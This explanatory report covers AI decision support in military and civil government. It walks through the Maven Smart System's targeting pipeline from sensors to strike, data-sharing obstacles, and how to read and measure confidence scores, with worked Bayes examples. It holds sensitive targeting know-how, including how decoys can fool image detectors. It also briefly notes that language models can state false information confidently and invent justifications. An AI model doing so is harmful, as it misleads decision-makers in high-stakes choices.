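# AI decision support in military and government decisions: data, trust and human judgement

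## What decision support is and who decides what

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather, analyse or present information, or to recommend an action, for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort surveillance images, propose targets and schedule aircraft. Civil authorities use them to flag benefit claims for checking or to forecast hospital demand. The person deciding may be an air-defence officer with seconds to act, a caseworker with a long queue of files, or a head of government. The decision is formally theirs in every case, but the main dispute is over how much of it they make in practice.

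In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals among the sources that decision support tools combine. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the tools' outputs into descriptions, such as a vehicle flagged in an image; predictions, such as where an enemy column will be tomorrow; and recommendations, such as which battery should fire on it. An officer can check a description against the image immediately, but can't check a prediction until events unfold. Judging a recommendation also depends on what the commander wants and what risks are acceptable.

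### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found no single clean definition in the literature. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, they describe a military decision support system as software that performs all six of these functions:

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps one knowledge base up to date | Radar tracks, weather reports and supply returns go into the same store |
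| Generate | Produces information fitted to one user's role | A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer rearranges the screen around one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | Once a person approves, the software sends a formatted fire order to an artillery unit |
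| Share | Passes all or part of the knowledge base to other authorised users | An ally receives a version without the secret material |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Targeting software reads the state of each battery from the artillery control system, so nobody retypes it |

This account is broader than the idea of a tool that informs somebody. "Automate" and "interface" mean that the software also helps carry out the decision, so an approval can set off a chain of actions with no further typing or telephoning. The account is also narrower in one respect, because it requires software to perform all six functions. A fraud model in a benefits office that only scores claims would not qualify, yet it plainly supports a decision, and the definition at the head of this section includes it.

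### The line between support and autonomy

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some classifications include landmines. They divide targeting into four phases: a force first sets its objectives, then develops targets and chooses the means of attack, then carries out the mission, and finally assesses the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the mission phase, while decision support can be used in any phase, including weeks before the mission, when an analyst first puts a name or a building on a list.

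An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can attack it at once, but if a decision support system makes the same mistake, people die only when somebody acts on it. The case for human approval rests on that extra step, and how much protection it gives depends on how carefully that person checks the system's output.

In practice, the line between supporting a decision and replacing it can blur. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems with rule-based software that, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched that mode on. Whether such a system supports a decision or replaces it depends on a setting. A person can also approve an attack without adding any judgement of their own. The ICRC warns of a user who launches an attack solely on the system's output and so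 becomes a "human rubber stamp". In *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), the ICRC takes the view that when the law assigns a decision to people, such as whether somebody is a lawful target, outputs may inform human judgement but must not replace it.

### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

Military writers often describe decisions with a cycle that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd made famous: observe, orient, decide, act. For example, an air-defence crew observes a new radar track. It orients by working out what the track probably is, given its height and speed, the civil flight schedule and the events of the past hour. It decides whether to engage, acts, and then observes the result, which starts the cycle again. A force that completes the cycle faster than its opponent leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

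Decision support mostly shortens "observe" and "orient", and automation shortens "act". "Decide" is then the slow step, and the people responsible for it come under pressure to speed up too. Advocates see the added speed as the main benefit. The ICRC accepts that faster and fuller analysis could help commanders spare civilians, but warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

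There are three usual ways to place a person in this cycle. With a human *in* the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a crew might do with an air-defence battery in automatic mode. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody is ready to intervene. A civilian example is a speed camera that issues fines without an officer looking at the photographs, at least until a driver appeals. Decision support by definition keeps a human in the loop, but the label doesn't specify how long the person had, what else they could see, or whether they could realistically refuse.

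### Three levels of decision

Armed forces distinguish tactical, operational and strategic decisions, and the division fits civil government tolerably well.

A tactical decision concerns a single engagement or case. An air defender, for example, has seconds or minutes to choose a response using a screen that shows which aircraft might be threats and which friendly units could intercept them. The data are mostly fresh sensor readings of physical objects, and a missile strike cannot be undone. A civil example is a caseworker deciding whether to suspend a benefit because software flagged the claim. The caseworker has hours or days and works from administrative records. The claimant can appeal, and a successful appeal restores the money, but by then the claimant may have missed rent and lost their home.

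Operational decisions concern how to plan a campaign or a service. For example, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the 72-hour cycle US commanders use to plan a day of air operations, which routinely involves hundreds of targets. Staff spend 12 hours turning guidance into objectives and 24 developing and ranking targets. They then take 30 hours, overlapping with the target work, to match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers, and another six to write the orders. Much of the recent target work has been done in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. Planners can revise the plan until the aircraft leave, but the process copes badly when a commander wants dozens of targets moved forward with a day or two of notice. One of the two authors saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira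 and Probasco argue that AI could shorten the cycle, chiefly by putting the scattered data in one place and by scheduling aircraft much as parcel firms schedule deliveries. The system they propose does not exist yet, so they estimate the gain from the structure of the task.

A health service's plan for winter beds and staff is a civil decision of the same kind. Managers have weeks to decide, use past admissions and current infection rates, and can move nurses again if the forecast is wrong.

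Strategic decisions are national choices, such as whether to go to war. Heads of government and their ministers make them over hours, weeks or months, with advice from senior commanders. A support system at this level might flag unusual behaviour by an adversary's forces and suggest ways to deter an attack. The evidence includes secret reports about other people's intentions, and past cases are few and unlike one another. A government also cannot undo the decision to start a war. In civil life, a cabinet deciding whether to close every school during an epidemic faces similar difficulties. It may have only days to decide, and the early data are poor. It can reopen the schools later, but it cannot restore the months that pupils have lost.

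Decisions at higher levels therefore tend to have less data behind them. In a summary published in April 2025, CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. According to CSET, no system can remove all the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do. So a good record in tracking missiles is weak evidence that software can forecast whether a government will attack. A decision made at one level can also have consequences at another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 as a tactical error, but it became an international crisis.

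### From checking plans to describing the battlefield

In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Fikes and Garvey (2020) consider a transport planning aid called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to be the US military's first major operational use of AI. It helped planners at US Transportation Command move forces to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning*, a 1991 paper by Bates, Ellard and colleagues from one of the firms that built DART, describes how planners used it. In a crisis, a planner retrieved a stored deployment plan, which might hold thousands of movement records, and changed the units, ports, ships and dates. DART then simulated the plan so the planner could check whether it met its objectives. People wrote the plans and used the software to test whether they were feasible. It seems safe to say that DART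 saved time, but the amount is less certain. Bates and colleagues, citing a personal communication, report that routine analysis fell from three days to one. Fikes and Garvey, relying on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon body that sponsored DART, report a fall from four days to a matter of hours. Hedberg (2002) reports a larger claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months.

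Later prototypes took on work closer to the commander's own thinking. CADET, which a Pittsburgh company developed for the US Army from 1996, took a brigade staff's outline of a battle and filled in the detail. It broke each task into smaller ones, assigned them to units, chose routes, estimated losses and fuel use, and applied rules about how the enemy would probably respond. In one test, nine serving officers graded battle schedules for five scenarios without knowing which came from the software. Staff teams had spent about 16 person-hours on each of their schedules, while CADET's took under two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of editing by a retired officer. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable. However, the officers graded the plans only on paper, and a test with so few judges and scenarios could miss a moderate difference in quality.

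Deep Green, a DARPA programme of 2008, was meant to keep commanders from running out of options. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, described the design in an interview for AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*. Officers would sketch options for their own side and the enemy's. One component would simulate the many ways these could play out, and another would compare the simulated branches with reports from the battle and alert the staff when a bad outcome became more likely. The goal was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and later in three minutes. Surdu contrasted this with research in which computers generate the options and people pick one. DARPA acknowledged in its solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-generated courses of action.

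The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because drones and satellites were recording more than analysts could watch. Its image-recognition software was meant to pick out objects of military interest for a person to examine. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a command platform that combines many sources of data. By 2025 the platform also included language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. They are meant to save staff reading and drafting time. DART's users could inspect the plan they had written themselves, but an officer who reads a machine's summary of a thousand reports has not seen most of what those reports contain. CSET also warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it.

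### Trust, and the questions it leaves

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better, or to prefer an equally good human source. Calibrated trust means relying on a system to the degree that it is reliable for the task at hand. An officer might rightly rely on a program's fuel estimates but discount its forecast of enemy intentions.

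Anyone assessing a particular system needs to find out what it contributes to the decision, when people should rely on its output, and what they must still do themselves.

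## How battlefield data becomes a proposed target

The Maven Smart System is the best-known AI decision support system in the US military. Palantir, which specialises in combining data, builds the software. Much of the public detail comes from demonstrations by Palantir and the Pentagon, which both have an interest in showing the system at its best. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on these demonstrations, company documents and press reporting.

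Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted rocket launcher at the edge of a village. Several steps lie between that footage and a strike.

### From sensors to a map

The footage first joins a pool of other data. According to CSIS, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The data goes into a shared store that users can open on a single map. Before Maven, many sensors had their own data formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts taken from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The risk at this step is that a feed stops or falls behind and nobody notices, because an hour-old position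 looks the same on a map as a live one unless the display marks its age.

Object detection comes next. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's images. Maven therefore runs computer-vision models over the images first. These models draw boxes around objects and give each box a label, such as "truck", and a score. Engineers train them on images in which people have already marked the objects. In the example, a yellow box appears around the launcher on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or corrects the label. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

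Detection can fail when images differ from those used in training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed Maven for artillery, saw a model's performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. This safeguard works only for errors people can see. Operators can easily spot a box wrongly drawn around a haystack, but if the model misses a launcher, the screen shows no box to alert them.

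The third step is fusion, which combines several reports into one track, a running record of a single object. Suppose a radar satellite has also picked up a large vehicle near the village, and somebody has intercepted a radio signal from the same area. Fusion software typically compares the place, time and type of each report to work out whether they concern the same object. If they seem to match, the officer sees one symbol on the map, with the separate sources behind it. A wrong match can attach a command post's radio signal to a farmer's lorry, which then looks like a military vehicle confirmed by several sources. Two reports can also seem independent when both come from the same image. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less themselves because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

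### From the map to a strike

So far the software has only described what is there. In target nomination, somebody proposes the launcher for attack. This step uses tracks and the commander's priorities to produce a ranked list of proposed targets. The corps rehearses it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that soldiers in these exercises narrow potential targets to those that are lawful and valid, then rank them. Nominating a target takes very little effort. In a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting one as "Left click, right click, left click." But the yellow box doesn't show whether the launcher is a burnt-out wreck or who lives in the house next to it, and a hurried officer can nominate the launcher without finding out.

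The software then helps match the target to a weapon. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user sees which aircraft or other strike assets are nearby and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks the candidates and, according to Tom's Hardware, also proposes munitions. The right weapon depends on the kind of target and on how much damage the commander wants, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can choose it reliably without experienced planners. A ranking can also mislead if it leaves out a relevant factor. For example, the aircraft that can arrive first may be carrying a bomb far too large for a launcher parked beside houses.

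The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. The approving commander needs legal advice, the evidence for the target, details of the proposed weapon and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. The commander then refuses the request or orders the strike. Maven supports this workflow, but outsiders know little about what a legal adviser sees on the screen or how long the review takes. CSIS's walk-through goes straight from choosing a strike asset to ordering the strike. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details because the system is in use. Neither account is evidence that lawyers are absent or that their review is thorough.

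After approval, Maven sends the target to the firing unit. General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps told a conference that the exercises began as a way to find potential targets with AI and pass them digitally to "a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). He also said the corps could complete a target pass in under a minute (C4ISRNET). Sending the data directly prevents typing errors, but it also removes a chance for somebody to notice that the coordinates were already wrong.

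Damage assessment is the last step. Drones and satellites film the site again, analysts judge what the strike did, and Maven stores their findings. Footage from above may show a burning truck but not whether it was a decoy or whether anybody died indoors. Planners use the assessments to draw up the next target list. If analysts wrongly record the launcher as destroyed, it drops off the list and can fire again. The village may suffer a second strike if they record a disabled launcher as working.

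### What language models added

Computer vision handles pictures, but much intelligence is text. Pentagon officials say Maven processes about six million pages a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). No staff could read that much. Language models let an analyst ask a question in ordinary words, such as which units have moved towards the river since Monday, and get an answer drawn from reports and detections.

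CSIS describes several tools of this kind. One answers questions about documents that the user uploads. Another lets staff set up assistants with access to their organisation's information, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions that rely on a language model. A fourth helps with the slow process of deciding which intelligence the US may release to allies. The tools have run on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which has since been in dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

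The more ambitious uses of language models are closer to the decision. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and develop courses of action. An analyst can check a claimed pattern against the original images, but an interpretation of intent is much harder to check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco prefer to use language models for narrow tasks, such as removing secret material from an order before an ally receives it, because the model has fewer chances to make things up.

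An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If both figures are right, targeting became fifty times faster overall, but they are one official's estimates and measure only speed.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters of Maven often cite a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and observed the corps during a development exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the corps's result to 2022 and the Iraq cell's to 2003, while CSIS places the corps's result in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

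The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, whereas the staff in 2003 had to find Iraqi forces that were trying to hide. AI was also not the only difference between the two cells. Maven gave the corps direct access to satellite data and replaced a manual process with a digital one, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the saving came from AI. The count of 20 probably leaves some people out, since at least 21 companies worked on the system and some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers.

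Even if the head counts are right, they measure only labour. The comparison treats the two cells' performance as equal and counts how many people each one needed. Comparing accuracy would require checking each cell's nominations against what was really on the ground and working out the share that were correct. Probasco gives no such figure for either cell, so the 20 people could have made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000.

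The ratio matters for human review because, if 20 people do the work of 2,000 in the same time, each target gets about a hundredth of the human attention it used to get. Cukor's rough figure of 97 percent for data gathering supports the argument that most of the lost attention was clerical. But even taking that figure literally, removing all the data gathering would cut the labour only about 33-fold, so a hundredfold cut would also require people to spend less time on analysis.

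Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How far Maven has spread

The corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and it didn't go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, and by early 2026 all US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that direct operations, had licences.

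The number of Maven users has grown quickly. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put it at 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran. These totals don't show how many people use Maven to choose targets. The Marine Corps, for example, now files its situation reports through a Maven application, and the totals include Marines who use Maven only for that.

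In a memo on 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the defence budget. That status would give Maven steadier funding than the temporary and experimental money that had paid for much of the corps's version. Feinberg also moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and made the Army responsible for the contracts. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, reported that the change had been ordered but not that it was complete.

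Use of Maven kept growing that autumn. Terrill reports that a licence effective from 1 October lets every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network it has permission to use. The earlier licence covered only certain commands and a single secret network. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training meeting. Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). He also listed logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

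Other armed forces have comparable systems, though the evidence on them is uneven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Ukraine's Delta with Israel's Gospel and Lavender as systems that draw intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting, but they stress that the systems differ substantially. For Delta, they cite work by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS on whether Ukraine already has the kind of network the Pentagon wants, which would connect the sensors and weapons of all the US military services. The US had not finished its own network, and CSIS notes that a government audit in April 2025 found the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that effort.

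Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that China is experimenting with decision support at both the tactical and the strategic level. The study they cite is titled *China's Military AI Wish List*. A list of what an army wants to buy is weak evidence of what it has in service, and doesn't support ranking Chinese systems against Maven.

### Two proposals outside targeting

Faster targeting lets artillery fire more often, so it runs out of ammunition sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore examine whether similar software could manage resupply, and whether it could shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air operations. Neither proposed system exists, although the Air Force has fielded some digital tools for parts of air operations planning.

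To resupply artillery, staff now forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, collect reports on what each unit has left, prepare an order, and plan how to move the ammunition past damaged roads and enemy fire. The status reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff do much of the coordination by voice, email and chat.

Maven already holds the planned targets, which software could use to forecast demand. The proposal would add data on stocks, trucks and drivers, and a live map of usable routes. The software could then keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send, and could produce a delivery plan in minutes. Commanders would decide whether to use the time saved to react faster or to examine the plan more carefully and try alternatives.

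In air tasking, planners fix the target list 36 hours before the flying day begins. To add a target after that, a commander has to take an aircraft from another mission and may also need to find another tanker, another escort and a crew with the right training. Each change causes others, and people can rarely work through them all in time. Commanders keep only a few aircraft on alert for unexpected targets.

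Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think allocating aircraft is the step best suited to automation. They compare it to parcel delivery, with bases as the warehouses and targets as the addresses. Software might produce a schedule in minutes, and they think the step could take a few hours with human review, instead of the current 12 to 18. Their baseline comes from a 2005 Air Force dissertation, but they found much the same process and timeline in a 2024 official manual. Software could also write most of the detailed orders, which specify call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling points. People would still choose weapons and plan individual missions.

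One weakness of the parcel comparison, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco partly concede, is that delivery companies don't have an enemy attacking their vans. An enemy can close a road or threaten a tanker because a plan depends on it, so past conditions are a less reliable guide for an air force than for a courier. The Army is funding research on routes through contested ground. The estimated savings will remain informed guesses until someone tests a complete system in realistic conditions.

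### Why data access is the main obstacle

Writing the software would take substantial work, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't think it is the hardest part, since businesses already run programs that perform similar tasks on a similar scale. Those businesses also have current data about their own vehicles, stocks and staff in one place. The US military's data is scattered among squadrons, depots and transport companies, often in local spreadsheets.

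In one example, a target requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. But only pilots with a particular qualification may use this missile, and the squadron doesn't share its training records, so the planners can't tell whether the mission is possible without phoning the squadron.

Inconsistent copies of the target list can also be dangerous. If a building is moved to the no-strike list because of new information, but one headquarters still has the old target list, its staff may plan an attack on that building.

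Units hold data back for partly sensible reasons. They worry that outsiders will misread their records, ignore the limits of the data or find embarrassing errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept these concerns but want the owners of the data to help design its use instead of restricting access. Orders alone have had limited success. A major Pentagon review called for better data sharing about twenty years ago, and further instructions followed, including one from the defense secretary in January 2026. The services now share intelligence and the positions of friendly units quite well, but they have made much less progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, drivers and spare parts.

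Stanley supported this diagnosis in September 2026. Harper quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply and logistics data, which it would need to do in a war lasting months. Mazol instead emphasised a shortage of secure computing power, because the Pentagon can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres. That constraint probably matters more for training image-recognition models than for scheduling trucks.

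Better access would not make the records accurate. If an artillery battery miscounts its remaining shells or reports them late, a connected system would include the mistake in a delivery plan within minutes, and trucks could set off for the wrong unit before anyone recounted.

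## What a confidence score does and does not tell a decision-maker

Image-recognition software gives each object it labels a confidence score. If it labels a truck "rocket launcher, 0.9", an officer will probably take this to mean a 90% chance that the truck is a launcher. That reading is justified only if somebody has checked past results in similar conditions and found that labels scored 0.9 were right nine times in ten. Without such a check, the officer can conclude only that the model ranked this truck above one it scored at 0.6.

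### Why most alarms can be false

Developers usually describe a detector by its sensitivity, the share of real launchers it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of other vehicles it flags. They can measure both on images whose contents they know. An officer looking at a flagged vehicle needs a different number, precision, which is the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined vehicles that are launchers.

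In an invented example, drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The detector flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 90 of the 288 flags are right, so precision is 31%. Precision is this low despite the 2% false positive rate because that rate applies to 99 times as many vehicles as the 90% sensitivity does.

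Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Here the precision is (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99), or 31%. If half the vehicles were launchers, as they might be in an artillery park or a set of test images, the detector's precision would be 98%. With only ten launchers among the 10,000 vehicles, it would be about 4%.

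"Accuracy", the share of all vehicles that the software classifies correctly, can hide this problem. The detector in the example misses 10 launchers and raises 198 false alarms, so it classifies about 97.9% of the vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

### When a second check helps

Suppose a second check with the same error rates examines the 288 flagged vehicles, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. It confirms as launchers 81 of the 90 real launchers and about 4 of the 198 other vehicles, which raises precision to about 95%. However, using both checks misses 19 launchers, compared with 10 for the detector alone.

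The gain is so large because each positive result multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. The odds are 1 to 99 before any check, and two positive results bring them to about 20 to 1.

The second multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to misclassify a lorry the detector got wrong than any other lorry. If the detector uses a camera, a radar that responds to metal might be close to independent of it. Another image model trained on the same pictures probably won't be, because a lorry carrying long pipes could look like a launcher to both.

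| Checks | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Second check with unrelated errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Second check that repeats half the false alarms | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Second check that repeats every result | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Research on language models suggests that different products make related mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

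Taking a vote among models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These were exam questions, so the percentages don't apply to finding vehicles in images. But they are a good reason for a buyer to measure how often two checks make the same errors before counting the checks as separate evidence.

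### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. To test this, an evaluator collects past outputs for which the truth is known and groups them by score. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct outputs in each group against the group's average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between score and share correct, weighted by group size.

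The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual outputs, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A claim made at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) applied these measures to a common substitute for confidence, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Participants in a graduate course put hard science questions to several OpenAI models 50 times each. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Using the rate of agreement as the model's confidence gave a Brier score of 0.42, worse than assigning 50% confidence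 to every answer. Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check of newer Claude models. Asking the same model again is similar to the case in the bottom row of the table, where the second check repeats every result of the first.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can have no calibration error if it gives every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. In the launcher example, software that scored all 10,000 vehicles at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding launchers. Its Brier score would be about 0.01, close to the ideal of zero, but only because launchers are rare. A fair comparison therefore measures how much better a model does than giving the base rate every time.

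Engineers can often correct poor calibration. If labels scored 0.9 have been right only 60% of the time, the display can show 0.6 instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind cut the calibration error of language models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The correction requires known answers for cases similar to those the model will handle in use.

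In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) concluded from earlier research that nobody yet knew how analysts use the uncertainty information that large AI models produce. They planned interviews to find out.

### Why a tested score can fail in use

In 2021, according to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time while its confidence score was 90%. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. His figures are rounded spoken estimates, but an officer could not rely on a score that was even roughly 65 points too high.

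The score stayed high because a typical image classifier divides its confidence among the labels it has learned. It has no label for "unlike anything in the training images", so an unfamiliar scene can still get a confident label. Collecting more varied images would help, but the Pentagon can't easily film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle the way a car company can film pedestrians. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial images.

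Moving a model to a new place can cause the same problem. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. That model might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. Changes in people's habits can also cause failures. During the pandemic in 2020, models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail. Field trials can reveal some of these failures before a force depends on the system.

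Calibration tests also assume that the labels are correct, but in military imagery a label is often an analyst's judgement about a vehicle that nobody has inspected up close. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles labelled as launchers in the test images were decoys. Even if the model's scores were perfectly calibrated to those labels, a score of 0.9 would mean only about a 72% chance of a real launcher.

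Agreement between analysts doesn't rule out a mistake they share. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two people graded language models' answers and agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both graded for correctness. A later audit found that both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although their own rules called for a separate category. The team had to change 247 labels.

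An enemy can fool a detector with decoys that resemble the targets it has learned to find. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, in which soldiers used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank. The exercise counted as a success because the inflatable tank was the intended target, but in a war the same result would waste a missile on a decoy.

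If the enemy adds 200 inflatable launchers to the 10,000 vehicles and the detector flags 90% of them, as it does real launchers, precision falls from 31% to 19%. If the second check also relies on shape and passes 90% of the flagged decoys, precision after both checks falls from 95% to 33%. Both devices still classify the original vehicles as accurately as before.

Old data can make a score irrelevant. In February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, that a target database still listed as part of a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019 using a tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Repeated reviews add little if each relies on the same old record.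 A warning about the age of the data may not be enough. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays claims by three CNN sources that officials ignored the targeting platform's alerts to recheck old intelligence.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the officer does have a trustworthy probability, p, that a vehicle is a launcher. Whether to strike still depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let C_wrong be the cost of striking something that isn't a launcher, and C_missed the cost of leaving a real launcher alone. The expected cost of striking is (1 − p) × C_wrong, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × C_missed. Striking has the lower expected cost when

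p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrongful strike counts as 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for striking is 19/20, or 95%. It is 50% if the two mistakes count equally, and 99% if a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad. In the launcher example, two independent checks give a probability just above 95%, which barely passes the first threshold. If the commander struck all 85 or so vehicles that passed both checks, about four strikes would hit something other than a launcher. After only one check, the probability is 31%, and striking would make sense only if a missed launcher were more than 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful strike.

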